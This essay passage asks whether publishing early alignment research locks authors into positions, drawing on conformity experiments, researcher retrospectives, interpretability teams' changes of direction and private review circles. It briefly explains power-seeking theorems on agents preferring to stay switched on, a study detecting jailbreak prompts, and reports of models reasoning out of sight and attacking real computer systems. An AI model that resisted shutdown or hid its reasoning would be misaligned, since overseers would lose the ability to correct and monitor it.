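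In *Integrity and accountability are core parts of rationality*, Habryka (2019) supports judging people by the standards they profess, but warns that if others punish someone for every change of mind, that person will probably stick to their stated principles for much longer than they otherwise would, even as evidence against those principles piles up. Habryka also warns organisations against trying to answer to "the public". Somebody will misunderstand a statement, the organisation will respond by saying less, and this will lead to more misunderstandings, until the organisation communicates only through a PR department.

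Wentworth withdrew his faulty proof only in private, but nobody has shown that he kept the withdrawal private to protect his reputation. Readers can't tell whether an author who posts no correction forgot to or feared embarrassment, so the effect of reputation is hard to measure.

### Private notes and signed sheets

If reputation matters, people should be less willing to give up a position that others can see. Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), compared private and public commitment using a task borrowed from the psychologist Solomon Asch. They asked 101 New York University students to judge which of three lines was as long as a fourth. On 12 of every 18 trials, three other people appeared to agree on a plainly wrong answer. In the face-to-face version, these people were the experimenters' accomplices. In the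 anonymous version, the students sat behind partitions, and the experimenters used lights to show false answers from the others. Each student did two rounds of 18 trials, and so could follow the group into error up to 24 times.

Some students wrote down their own answer before they saw the others' answers. They wrote on an erasable pad they wiped after each trial, an unsigned sheet they later threw away, or a signed sheet they knew they would have to hand in.

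| Commitment before seeing the group's answers | Mean errors, anonymous | Mean errors, face to face |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Erasable pad | 3.90 | – |
| Unsigned sheet, thrown away | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Signed sheet, handed in | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Writing an answer down made students much less likely to abandon it, but signing the sheet and handing it in added nothing. Face to face, the students who signed followed the group slightly more often than those who didn't. The difference was larger between students who wrote on sheets and those who wrote on a pad and then wiped it, who followed the group more often. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with unsigned sheets still felt that others could see their answers, and that wiping the pad removed this feeling. If so, even an imagined audience matters. But the sheets also lasted longer than the writing on the pad, so the students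 may have been responding to a permanent record, regardless of who could read it. In that case, authors who keep dated private notes would also feel some pressure to keep their position.

Commitment helped people in this experiment because it kept them to their first answer, which was usually right, when the group was wrong. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that social pressure can support independent judgement as well as undermine it. Applying their results to lock-in requires assuming that the students would have stuck just as firmly to a wrong answer when the group was right, which Deutsch and Gerard didn't test.

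*Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists two successful replications of Asch's basic effect, in which people went along with the majority's wrong answer about a third of the time. Both tested the effect of group pressure, not of writing an answer down first. The evidence on commitment comes from conditions with only 11 to 13 students each, much like the small experiments that Vaidis and colleagues set out to check.

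### From testing an idea to defending it

Before publishing, an author who expects criticism has a reason to look for weaknesses in the idea, so that strangers don't find them first. After publication, the same critics give the author a reason to look for arguments that the idea was right. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has described writing in order to be defensible. Someone who spends weeks collecting only supporting arguments will probably become more confident, so the main effect is to entrench the belief. Collecting those arguments also takes time that could have been spent testing the idea.

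Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger looked for this change directly in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989). They asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some participants were told their answers were anonymous. The others expected to justify their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant, whose views were either unknown to them or known to be consistently liberal or consistently conservative. Some people had five minutes to write down their private thoughts before rating the policies, and the rest rated the policies first.

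Two scorers then rated the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who called capital punishment barbaric and couldn't see why anyone disagreed got a 1. A 3 went to people who saw two sides, for instance that some crimes seem to warrant execution but courts make mistakes. A 5 went to people who connected the two sides, perhaps by explaining when one should outweigh the other.

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before stating a position | Thoughts written after |
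|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People's thinking was most complex when they had not yet taken a position and expected to discuss the issue with someone whose views they didn't know. Among those who had already taken a position, people who expected this conversation thought more simply than people with no audience. For people with no audience, taking a position first made no significant difference. So thinking narrowed only when people had both committed to a position and expected to answer for it, which is the situation of an author who has just posted.

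These changes are small and near the bottom of the scale. Even the highest average was well below 3, so most people were fairly one-sided throughout. Complex thoughts also aren't always more accurate, and a person who gave one decisive argument would get a low score. Earlier experiments by Tetlock and others do support the more encouraging half of the result. In those, people who expected to justify their views paid more attention to evidence against their first impressions and were less overconfident.

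Tetlock and colleagues also found that people shifted towards their audience's views when they knew what those views were. On a 7-point scale where higher scores were more liberal, people who wrote their thoughts first averaged 5.49 if they expected to meet a liberal and 4.37 if they expected a conservative, compared with 4.80 for those with no audience. People who stated their position first showed no significant shift. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience and snap back when it goes away. A forum author who knows what most readers think might shift towards their views while drafting. If that audience stays for years, the author may have to keep defending a position they held only because of it.

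### An agenda with people in it

Research effort gets locked into an idea when other people build on it, because this makes the idea harder for its author to leave. The author gives a line of work a name and some vocabulary, newcomers learn the terms and choose projects that use them, and funders award grants for it. If the author then loses faith in the idea, leaving means disappointing collaborators, explaining the change to funders and learning to describe problems in somebody else's terms.

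Of the four mechanisms, attracting followers depends most clearly on publication, because people can't join an agenda they haven't heard of. A finished paper can attract followers too, but when an author publishes early, people may organise their work around an idea before anyone has checked it, as some junior researchers seem to have done with natural abstractions.

Staying with an agenda can be the right choice, because switching means losing some work. Suppose a team produces 10 units of useful work a year on its present agenda and could produce 14 on a better one, but only after six months of retraining, during which it would produce nothing. Over one year, the team would produce 10 units by staying and 7 by switching, so with a one-year grant it should stay. Over three years, it would produce 30 by staying and 35 by switching, so with three years of funding it should switch. The team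 is locked in only if it stays when the future gains from switching outweigh the future losses. The years already spent shouldn't affect the decision, except through the skills the team gained.

People find it hard to ignore the years they have already spent on an idea, especially when their jobs are at risk. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers who had little job security and answered to a sceptical board were the most likely to put more resources into a failing policy. An independent researcher on a one-year grant is in a similar position when a doubtful funder asks how the work is going. Tenure, one of the remedies in *Cached Selves*, would help here even if the psychology in the rest of the post were wrong.

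Allies can also change what an author believes. Salamon and Rayhawk worried that if they said things to attract donors or get colleagues to cooperate, their own beliefs would drift towards what those people wanted to hear. Deutsch and Gerard told 15 students in the anonymous version that they belonged to a team, and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. These students made an average of 12.47 errors by following the others, about twice as many as students with no team, although each error hurt their team's chances. Seven of the 15 mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers in advertising, found that having to justify a decision can lead people to stress information that is acceptable to those they answer to, even when it isn't the most accurate. A researcher with an agenda may therefore come to prefer the kinds of evidence that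 the agenda's followers respect.

### From the laboratory to a research post

Lock-in could be weaker or stronger in alignment research than in the experiments, which took minutes and mostly involved strangers whom the participants had no reason to meet again. A research post stays online for years, and its readers may include future employers. Its author therefore has more to lose by changing position, but also more time to cool down and more chances to see new evidence. The experiments were too short to show which effect is larger.

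An expert reader on a forum can also show that a rebuttal fails, whereas another student might accept any fluent defence of capital punishment. Defending a bad idea to a well-informed audience is therefore less rewarding, at least when the dispute is about something people can check. Once Harms had worked through an example in which the formula rewarded ruining the world, there was little left to defend. Claims that an agenda is promising, or that a problem will prove tractable, leave far more room for argument. If publishing does cause lock-in, it probably does so mostly with claims like these.

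Tetlock told Beck that accountability works best when people don't know their audience's views and don't feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done. A forum author can meet the second condition only until the first post goes up. After publishing part one of a sequence, the author can still think freely about a separate question in part three. But if part three depends on an assumption made in part one, doubting that assumption means doubting a position the author has already taken in public.

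A more basic gap is that neither Deutsch and Gerard nor Tetlock and colleagues measured whether people failed to change their minds when the evidence warranted it. Deutsch and Gerard's students faced a group that was wrong, and Tetlock's participants, who wrote about capital punishment, got no new evidence. Unlike the participants in these experiments, researchers have often spent months on an idea before they post it, and they may already be so attached to it that publishing adds very little.

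### Why publishing might loosen a position

Some of these pressures can also help a correction last. When an author publicly admits an error, readers can cite the admission to object if the old claim reappears. Harms put warnings on the *CAST* sequence, so anyone who sees the broken formula in later work can point to the warnings. Readers can't hold an author to a private correction, such as Wentworth's, and the author can quietly reverse it.

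Communities can also make it easier for authors to change their minds by rewarding those who do. Readers gave Harms's admission far more karma than the formula itself. This is only one case, and in some respects an easy one, because Harms was giving up a formula, not a whole research programme. But it shows that a LessWrong author can admit a serious mistake and get a warm reception. Readers could go further and judge authors by how carefully they reached a view instead of by whether they kept it.

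Many people on LessWrong write under pseudonyms, which should make a reversal less damaging to their careers, but an author who has built up karma and respect under a pseudonym for ten years still has a reputation to lose. People can also become attached to what they have written even when their real names aren't on it. In the anonymous version of Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who left their sheets unsigned stuck to their answers just as firmly as those who signed.

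## Do researchers who have published a position change their minds?

The laboratory experiments can't establish whether researchers give up a published position when later evidence contradicts it. But some alignment researchers have described how their own views changed over several years, in retrospectives, lists of mistakes and yearly progress reports. Alex Turner has been more candid than most, and his account offers some support to both sides of the dispute about early posting.

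### Turner's theorems

In 2022 Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, looked back on the last four years of his PhD. He had spent much of that time on impact measures and power-seeking theorems, and thought he should have stopped working on both "way earlier".

An impact measure penalises an AI for changing the world more than its task requires. In Turner's version, attainable utility preservation, the AI loses points when it changes its own ability to pursue some other goal. Even a randomly generated goal was enough to make an AI behave cautiously in complicated environments. Turner later called the method pointless for aligning AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, though he still thought the result was cool.

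The theorems explain why AI systems with very different goals might all seek power. Suppose an agent must choose between a door that leads to one final outcome and a door that leads to a choice of three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it will choose the second door three times out of four. Being switched off is like the first door because it leaves the agent with a single outcome, so for most goals the best plan involves staying on.

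Not everyone agreed that Turner had stayed with the theorems too long. One reader had also moved on from impact measures, but often sent the power-seeking paper to machine learning researchers who doubted that alignment was hard. Turner asked the reader to imagine a future historian writing that alignment might never have been solved without his theorems. That seemed unlikely to him, but he admitted that this kind of test can make almost any research look unimportant. It isn't clear that the evidence warranted dropping the theorems, so they may not be an example of lock-in.

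Turner gave several reasons for carrying on. He felt insecure about his credentials when he started, and decided to earn respect first because other people's feedback seemed a better guide than his own taste. He then worried about upvotes, about winning arguments, and about a commenter tearing down a whole post over a careless mistake. He also enjoyed proving theorems about problems with clear boundaries. In 2019 another researcher, Daniel Filan, suggested that he put together a picture of the whole alignment problem. Turner felt he wasn't ready and told himself that it made more sense to keep reading papers, which he later called a rationalisation.

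Turner's fear of commenters pushed him towards work he could defend, which gives critics of early posting some support. But he would probably have enjoyed proving theorems just as much in a private notebook. His fear also mostly made him cautious before he posted, whereas the critics worry mainly about what happens afterwards. Filan's advice was the kind of early critique that supporters of early posting hope for. Turner received it in person, from someone who knew the subject, about three years before the retrospective, but didn't act on it.

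Another reader thought Turner was being too hard on himself. The reader argued that a new student who finds an expert's argument confusing has usually misunderstood it, so it makes sense to defer at first and build credibility through careful work. Once established, a researcher can stake some of that credibility on a risky idea, as Turner did next.

### A 5% chance, in public

A few months before the retrospective, Quintin Pope brought Turner what he described as a new way of thinking about alignment. Pope had been asking why neuroscientists don't wirehead themselves by directly stimulating their brains' reward systems. Evolution can't have prepared people for this temptation, yet most neuroscientists don't want to do it. Pope and Turner's answer became known as shard theory. According to the theory, learning builds many separate drives, or "shards", each active in certain situations, and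 a mind's values consist of these drives instead of a single desire for reward. A neuroscientist who cares about family and work would not want to wirehead because she would see that it serves neither.

Within days Turner noticed that he expected to end up thinking Pope was broadly right, but wasn't letting himself believe it yet because thinking anyone could solve alignment would seem not sceptical enough. Someone who expects to be more optimistic next week has no good reason to wait, so he raised his estimate at once. He put the chance that the theory was a direct and reasonably short path to solving alignment at about 5%.

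Turner decided that this was enough to justify risking some of his reputation to get more people looking at the theory quickly, although he expected to end up looking a little silly. He wrote that he would previously have told himself to avoid "risky public declarations" by working out the missing parts first. He now thought of that as cowardice passing for prudence. His reasoning is a good argument for posting early when an idea is unlikely to work but would be enormously valuable if it did, because delay could harm everyone, while posting risks only a little embarrassment for one person.

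Around the same time, Turner lost faith in several older approaches to alignment, including his own attainable utility preservation, although shard theory hadn't given him any specific objections to them. He suspected that he had kept hoping they could work because he didn't want to admit how confused he was, and that a new reason for hope had made it emotionally safe to give them up.

If he was right about this, no critic could have changed his mind much sooner by finding another flaw, because he first needed something else to believe in. This is a form of lock-in, but publication contributed little to it, since he had been hiding his confusion from himself as well as from his readers.

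### Losing a bet

Turner also keeps a public list of his significant mistakes, modelled on one by the blogger Scott Alexander. His July 2022 entry concerns the assumption behind much of his earlier work. He had spent thousands of hours proving theorems about agents that either maximise reward perfectly or come from a good enough training process. He later realised that an AI trained with rewards need not want reward. During training, the reward often just determines how strongly each example changes the network, much as a teacher's praise might strengthen a habit in a pupil who never thinks about praise. The theorems may still be valid for ideal agents, but they are less informative than he had assumed about the systems companies train.

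The January 2025 entry is about steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction, for instance to make it friendlier. Turner had come up with one in 2023 while trying to change how strongly an AI agent sought cheese. He was thinking in terms of shards, and expected a language model to have a "truthful mode" that wasn't always fully active. He therefore expected that adding the right vector would make the model more truthful in general.

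At first this seemed to work. Turner's team trained vectors for two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 model, Flash and Pro, and raised the models' scores by more than 10% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to get models to repeat common falsehoods. The models kept most of their other abilities. The team then switched to an updated Gemini 1.5, on which prompting worked much better than before. The vectors couldn't outperform prompting, and the project ended.

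Turner noticed himself straining to explain the results away as they came in. He asked himself what hurt most and realized it was losing a bet. He made himself say aloud that he had been wrong to be excited about this research direction, and that Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, had been more right. He wrote that it became easier after that, because he had already made the admission he was afraid of.

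The bet made changing his mind more painful, as critics of public commitment would expect, because somebody else would know he had lost. But because a bet has a winner and a loser, it also made it hard for him to keep saying that the idea was promising and needed a little more time. He counted the result as slight evidence against shard theory and against his understanding of how models work, which seems about right for one training method and one test. He didn't give a new figure to compare with his original 5%, so readers can't tell how much his confidence in the theory as a whole has changed.

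### Wentworth's yearly plans

Turner wrote about his mistakes after he recognised them. John Wentworth, whose work on natural abstractions Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed, has instead published an update on his agenda around the end of nearly every year, whether or not anything has changed. These posts record both what he expected and what happened.

In *The Plan*, published in late 2021, Wentworth gave himself a better than even chance of solving alignment in time, with a median guess that AGI was 10 to 15 years away. He planned to clear up basic confusions about what an agent is, then build an AI that learned human values and pursued them. He expected the field to settle on a shared set of questions and tools within about five years. He also hoped to demonstrate efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions in the first half of 2022.

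Wentworth still did not have the algorithms when he wrote *The Plan* (2022). He reported that he and a colleague had tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells that switch on and off, and had basically failed. An experiment on an image-generating network had gone better. He was still slightly more optimistic than the year before, because the theory had advanced faster than he expected. He noted that theory advancing faster than practice can be a sign that it has lost touch with reality, but thought the gap was still too small to worry about.

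Wentworth did change his mind about what goal to give an AI. He had mostly ignored corrigibility, the goal that Harms later proposed, because he doubted that it was coherent. Eliezer Yudkowsky persuaded him in conversation to look again, arguing that people want AI systems to be corrigible, so anyone who hopes to express human values mathematically will have to express that wish too and will run into the same difficulties. Wentworth reread MIRI's discouraging results on corrigibility and found them less impressive than he had assumed. He decided that researchers should choose from the goals that an AI's own concepts can naturally express.

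This didn't change Wentworth's daily work, for reasons he gave in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*. Someone trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 couldn't have known which design would succeed, but fast prototyping and good measurements would have helped with almost any design. Wentworth called problems that matter across most plans "robust bottlenecks" and thought that understanding abstraction was one. If most approaches to safe AI depend on it, a researcher can change their long-term goal and still work on the same problem next.

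That is a good reason to keep working on a problem, but a researcher could also use it to justify never leaving, because he can nearly always find a new plan that needs the old work. Wentworth offered one outside check. If abstraction is a bottleneck for many approaches, researchers with different agendas should arrive at it over time, and he thought Paul Christiano and another theorist, Scott Garrabrant, recently had. In the 2022 update he went further and gave a 40% chance that within a year or two the field would be working mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

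*The Plan* (2023) restated the agenda around that goal. Researchers would learn to read an AI's internal concepts reliably, find a suitable goal among them, and redirect the AI's search towards it. Wentworth still considered abstraction the main bottleneck. He also thought he had just overcome the biggest weakness in his mathematics, which was that it couldn't handle approximation, with an idea called a natural latent. Roughly, this is a summary that an observer could work out from any of several parts of a system, and that accounts for everything those parts have in common. For example, many small regions of a gas give about the same estimate of its energy, and an observer who knows the energy learns almost nothing more about one region by studying a distant one.

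A year later, Wentworth was much gloomier. He wrote in *The Plan* (2024) that he had largely given up hope that the field would soon agree on its questions and tools, and that his chance of a good outcome had fallen below 50%. He and his collaborator David Lorell had spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that would let users change meaningful parts of a picture, such as the position of one person's head. It didn't work well, and they learned so little from the failure that they called the project "a pretty major mistake". They estimated they would need to become three to four times as productive to be on track.

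In the latest update, *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth said that the plan hadn't changed much. He and Lorell had moved on from natural latents and were looking for the next step in the theory. One open problem was how laws relating high-level quantities, such as the gas laws, follow from lower-level details. Another was how a network comes to represent the structure of its environment.

Commenters doubted that they were close. One thought that concepts such as love and humour might depend on how a particular mind is built, so that an AI wouldn't naturally share them, and accused Wentworth of jumping from a few examples to a general theory. Another compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for the formula for a strong economy. These are large objections to an agenda that was by then about five years old, and readers had raised similar doubts years before.

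A third commenter asked what had happened to Wentworth's forecast of when AGI would arrive. In 2024 he had guessed that people were too excited about OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3. If that was right, he expected AGI to be about ten years away and another AI winter, a slump in progress and interest, to be likely within a year or so. If it was wrong, he thought dangerous self-improving AI might be only two or three years away. No winter came, which by his reasoning should have made the shorter forecast more likely. The 2025 update doesn't give a new forecast or a new estimate of the chance of success.

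Wentworth's beliefs were clearly not locked in over these years. His optimism rose a little and then fell a lot, and he said so publicly both times. His research stayed on abstraction throughout, and it is harder to say whether that was lock-in. Other researchers have not converged on abstraction, which counts somewhat against his claim that it is everybody's bottleneck, but he thinks they are making a mistake by concentrating on language models. If he is right, their failure to join him is only weak evidence that he should leave abstraction.

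Steven Byrnes, who also publishes yearly reviews, has moved even less on one central point. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) says the main threat is still the one that motivated a hobby blog in 2019. Byrnes thinks that human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm centred on the cortex, that this algorithm is different from language models and more powerful, and that the danger is someone building an AI that works the same way. Language models have improved enormously since 2019, which makes it less obvious that anyone needs a brain-like algorithm to build dangerous AI. But that progress doesn't refute the claim that a more powerful algorithm exists, so holding this belief for seven years isn't enough to show lock-in.

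### Two teams that changed direction

Research teams have changed course more sharply. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which tries to work out what happens inside AI models, had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that describe a model's internal activity using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to a concept people could understand. But nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the features with, so it was hard to tell how well the method worked.

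In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a more practical test. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were going to be very useful eventually, they should already make something possible that was hard before. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests to a model, even when the user disguises them with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's safeguards. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples with four kinds of jailbreak, then tested them on 3,850 examples from different datasets, with two kinds of jailbreak that weren't in the training data.

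The team compared a detector built from a few meaningful features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a learned weighted sum of the model's internal activity. They had expected the probe to rely on accidental patterns in the training data and the detector to work better on new cases.

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's full activity | Nearly perfect, including on the new cases |
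| One autoencoder feature | Couldn't even fit the training examples |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Fitted the training examples but did distinctly worse on the new cases |
| Features from an autoencoder given extra training on chats | Closed only about half the gap to the linear probe |

A linear probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding relevant information. The features did help Smith and colleagues find accidental patterns in the data, such as one set of prompts tending to end in brackets. They removed these patterns before comparing the detectors, and noted that this slightly favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned them.

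The team wouldn't have changed direction because of this experiment alone, but other groups had also reported disappointing results, and successes against good baselines were rare. The team gave fundamental work on sparse autoencoders lower priority and suggested that the whole field had invested too much in them. It said it might return to this work if it found a particularly important and tractable research idea, or if there was significant progress on the method's core problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) later described a broader move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems on which the team could measure progress.

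The March post collected informal findings that the team didn't think would make a good paper. Without a forum, some of these negative results might never have appeared. Early posting seems to have done little harm in a related case, too. Another group posted early results on using sparse autoencoders as detectors, then ran a more rigorous study over the next few months. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they contradicted their first post, reporting that their results were now "substantially more negative".

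Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change, though partly for different reasons. For years its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that over the past year the team had shifted towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, but new needs were also a large part of the reason. Recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less by reading their output. Models had also attacked real computer systems, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been thinking at the time.

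A team that changes its priorities because the world needs something else may still believe that full understanding is possible and worth having. Lindsey's announcement is therefore evidence that researchers don't always keep working on a published agenda, but weaker evidence that they give up published beliefs.

Both teams also work for large companies with many other uses for their skills, and their members could drop a method and keep their jobs, colleagues and computers. An independent researcher whose grant is for one agenda has much more to lose, so the teams' example may not apply to the people most at risk of lock-in.

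Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, has also reversed a published position, but became more hopeful. Early researchers found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, including a famous one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks store unrelated concepts in the same neurons when they run out of neurons, so people built sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that "much of the field, including me" misread this evidence. On this account, one much-studied image model was hard to interpret mostly because of its design and weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, people could easily interpret 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer, where they had once understood almost none.

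Cammarata and the DeepMind team both moved away from sparse autoencoders, but they disagree about whether anyone should still hope to understand networks completely, so at least one of them has moved in the wrong direction on that question. A change of mind shows that an author can give up a position, but not that the new position is right.

### What other scientists admit

Psychologists have studied their own willingness to change their minds more systematically than alignment researchers have. In the Loss-of-Confidence Project, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) invited psychologists to write publicly about one of their own findings that they no longer trusted. Each contributor had to take responsibility for a problem in the study's theory or methods, so someone else's failure to replicate the result wasn't enough. The project published 13 statements.

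Thirteen is very few for a whole discipline, but the team also anonymously surveyed 316 scientists from psychology and other fields. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* reports that 44% of respondents had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings. More than half of those blamed a mistake or poor judgement by the researchers. Fewer than one in five had made their loss of confidence public.

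Respondents chose to take part, and scientists with doubts may have found the survey more interesting, so 44% could be too high for scientists in general. The gap between private doubt and public correction is more informative because both figures come from the same people. Most of those who had lost confidence in a finding had left their published statements unchanged.

In *Psychologists Update Their Beliefs About Effect Sizes After Replication Studies* (2021), McDiarmid, Tullett and colleagues asked research psychologists how large they thought certain effects were, before and after four large projects tried to replicate them. This meant the study didn't have to rely on people's memories of changing their minds. The psychologists' estimates moved towards the new results by about as much as they had predicted, but by less than a statistical model implied was right for someone who trusted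 the replications.

For example, suppose a psychologist thinks an effect has a size of 0.4, and a replication then finds 0.1. If the replication should get twice as much weight as everything the psychologist knew before, the new estimate should be 0.2. A psychologist who settles on 0.3 has moved in the right direction but only half as far as the evidence justifies. These numbers are invented, but the study found this general pattern.

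The researchers also found no evidence that psychologists became more critical of a replication when it threatened their existing beliefs, or that those with a personal stake in an effect changed their estimates less. Participants who scored higher on intellectual humility changed their estimates slightly more.

This is encouraging for people who post early, since having a stake in a claim didn't visibly stop psychologists from changing their beliefs. But they gave their estimates in a survey and weren't asked to retract anything in front of colleagues. They also had numerical results from large, careful replications. Alignment researchers rarely get evidence that clear about whether an agenda is promising. Together, the two studies suggest that scientists change their public statements less often than their private beliefs.

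### Why the cases don't give a rate

The alignment cases can't show what share of authors change their minds after publishing an idea that turns out to be wrong, because people who never change their minds don't write retrospectives about changing them.

Retrospectives don't show how often researchers change their minds about failed ideas, because only those who changed their minds write them. Suppose 100 authors publish ideas that later fail, and half of those who eventually change their minds write about it. There will be 10 retrospectives if 20 authors change their minds and 40 if 80 do. A reader who finds 10 can't tell whether those are all of them or only a quarter.

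Readers learn of Turner's retrospective, Harms's retraction and Wentworth's concessions to his reviewers in this way. Wentworth's yearly updates are slightly better evidence, because he writes them whether or not he has changed his mind. But someone who volunteers to report on their own progress every year is probably more willing than most to admit that it has gone badly.

Authors who work privately are even harder to study, because they leave no record whether they drop a bad idea after a week or spend ten years on it without publishing. So even an accurate count of stubborn forum authors wouldn't show that posting made them stubborn. To test that, researchers would need to follow similar authors with similar ideas, some of whom published early and some of whom waited, and record who changed their minds when the evidence went against their ideas, and nobody has done this.

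The authors being compared would have to be similar, because people choose when to post. Those who publish half-formed ideas may be more confident than those who wait, which would make posting appear to cause stubbornness, or they may be more relaxed about being wrong, which would make it appear harmless. Even Turner, who has examined his own motives unusually closely, can't say how long he would have kept proving theorems if he had never posted any of them. He might have stopped sooner without commenters to fear, but he also ignored advice that Filan gave him privately in 2019.

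## What do private drafts and review circles gain and lose?

An author who doesn't want to post an unfinished idea can first send a draft to a review circle, a small group they have chosen to comment on it privately. If this works as intended, the author gets early criticism without taking a public position. Many alignment researchers already do this, usually in Google Docs.

### Why private drafts attract comments

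In *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?*, Wei Dai (2019) reported that AI safety drafts shared in private Google Docs quickly attracted long discussions, often with about ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post. Some comments only pointed out typos, but many were substantial, and some came from people who almost never wrote in public. Dai preferred commenting in public and wanted to know why others didn't.

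Dai was relying on an impression rather than a count. Drafts that reach someone as well known as Dai probably come from well-connected authors writing about subjects many researchers care about, so they might have drawn unusually many comments in public too. But nobody who replied to Dai disputed the difference, and several recognised it in their own habits.

One reason people comment privately is that it takes less work. Lukas Gloor said that polishing a comment for the public took three to five times as long, which often removed the motivation to write it. In public, Gloor also felt a strong urge to add tedious qualifications, because strangers might mistake a remark about what an AI might do for a confident prediction, while people who know Gloor well can tell it is only a possibility to consider. ESRogs thought people didn't want to go on the record with a casual thought, especially if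 they represented an organisation. Dr. Jamchie guessed that they liked not having to worry about losing karma.

Document-sharing software also makes feedback easier to give and use. ESRogs liked being able to attach a comment to a particular line. Raemon, of the LessWrong team, added that readers of a Google Doc can suggest new wording and discuss each other's suggestions, so the second draft emerges almost unnoticed. On a forum, the author has to set aside time to work the comments into a new version, and publishing a second draft feels odd because publishing the first one felt final. An edit that would simply improve a sentence in a shared draft also becomes a correction to a public statement once the post is up.

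Thrasymachus, who shares drafts privately, defended the practice by emphasising that authors can choose their critics. Authors usually know who is likely to improve their work, and inviting everybody lowers the average quality of the comments. Sending someone a draft also implies a promise to take their criticism seriously, which no author makes to every commenter on a post. Another user added that an invitation makes people feel specifically asked for. It also makes a particular person responsible for checking the draft, which a forum post doesn't. Thrasymachus also wanted to make embarrassing mistakes in private rather than leave them on the public record indefinitely.

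Elo thought that in a Google Doc, both the author and the commenter assume a comment is there to help, whereas comments on LessWrong often just tell authors that they are wrong. Habryka considered this difference partly a fault the site could fix and partly a consequence of having a large audience. In Habryka's view, a conversation is usually about as collaborative as the least trusting pair of participants allows. Five people form 10 pairs, but fifty form 1,225, so a large group is much more likely to include two people who don't trust each other.

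### A division of labour

Thrasymachus thought the arrangement helped the whole community as well as authors. Small networks would refine early work while little was at stake, and the public would test the finished version. Readers would then know that an author who published was staking their reputation on the work being worth reading. Thrasymachus wanted public discussion to be fairly adversarial because it might expose a serious objection that the author's circle had missed because it was an echo chamber.

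Chan, Lang and Jenner's review of natural abstractions worked roughly like this, with a private draft for Wentworth first and a public argument afterwards.

An error that survives private drafting and review is harder to correct, because the author has built more on it by the time strangers see the work. If publishing means vouching for an idea, retracting it is also more embarrassing than retracting a quick take that everybody knew was a guess. An author who uses a review circle will therefore probably change position less often after publication, partly because fewer errors remain and partly because correcting them is more painful. Someone who saw only the published work couldn't tell how much each reason contributed.

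An author who keeps a draft private has no public statement to retract, and followers and funders can't organise their work around the idea before anyone has checked it. Privacy may do much less to keep the author's own beliefs flexible, since even writing answers on throwaway sheets made students stick to them in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment.

Some researchers keep their work private for safety. They worry that an insight into how AI systems work will help people build dangerous AI sooner than it helps anyone make AI safe, and a few would share nearly all such ideas only with trusted colleagues or with no one. Others answer that ideas that speed up AI are hard to find, that the main shortage is knowledge of which ideas are correct, and that researchers who are afraid to talk do worse work. This dispute is separate from lock-in, because someone who fears helping the wrong people has the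 same reason to stay silent whether or not publishing makes authors stubborn.

### What a private discussion loses

Dai's original complaint was that private review wastes arguments. Authors leave out many of the arguments raised in comments on private drafts, because they disagree with them or because the piece is already too long, and the public never sees them. Losing the objections an author disagrees with matters most, since a stubborn author will reject good objections along with bad ones. On a forum, readers can still see a rejected objection under the post and judge it for themselves.

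Thrasymachus was less concerned, since commenters can rewrite their private comments and post them. Someone replied that in practice they don't, and that reminding them wouldn't change their incentives. Raemon wanted a button that would publish a document's comments along with the finished text, but thought it would take a lot of work to build. Even linking to an old private discussion is awkward because, as Tomasik points out, you first have to ask the participants for permission.

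Thrasymachus thought the biggest drawback of private networks was that they excluded people who would be good at reviewing drafts or would benefit from having theirs reviewed. The suggested way in was to be noticed. For example, if Alice sees Bob making good comments in public, she may send him her next draft. Thrasymachus objected that people could watch for promising outsiders but generally don't. Strangers can find public discussions through a search engine, which they can't do with private documents. Tomasik reports that more than half of those who said how they had discovered Felicifia, a public forum he used, had found it through Google. Outsiders also fall behind because they hear about ideas only after insiders have been discussing them for months.

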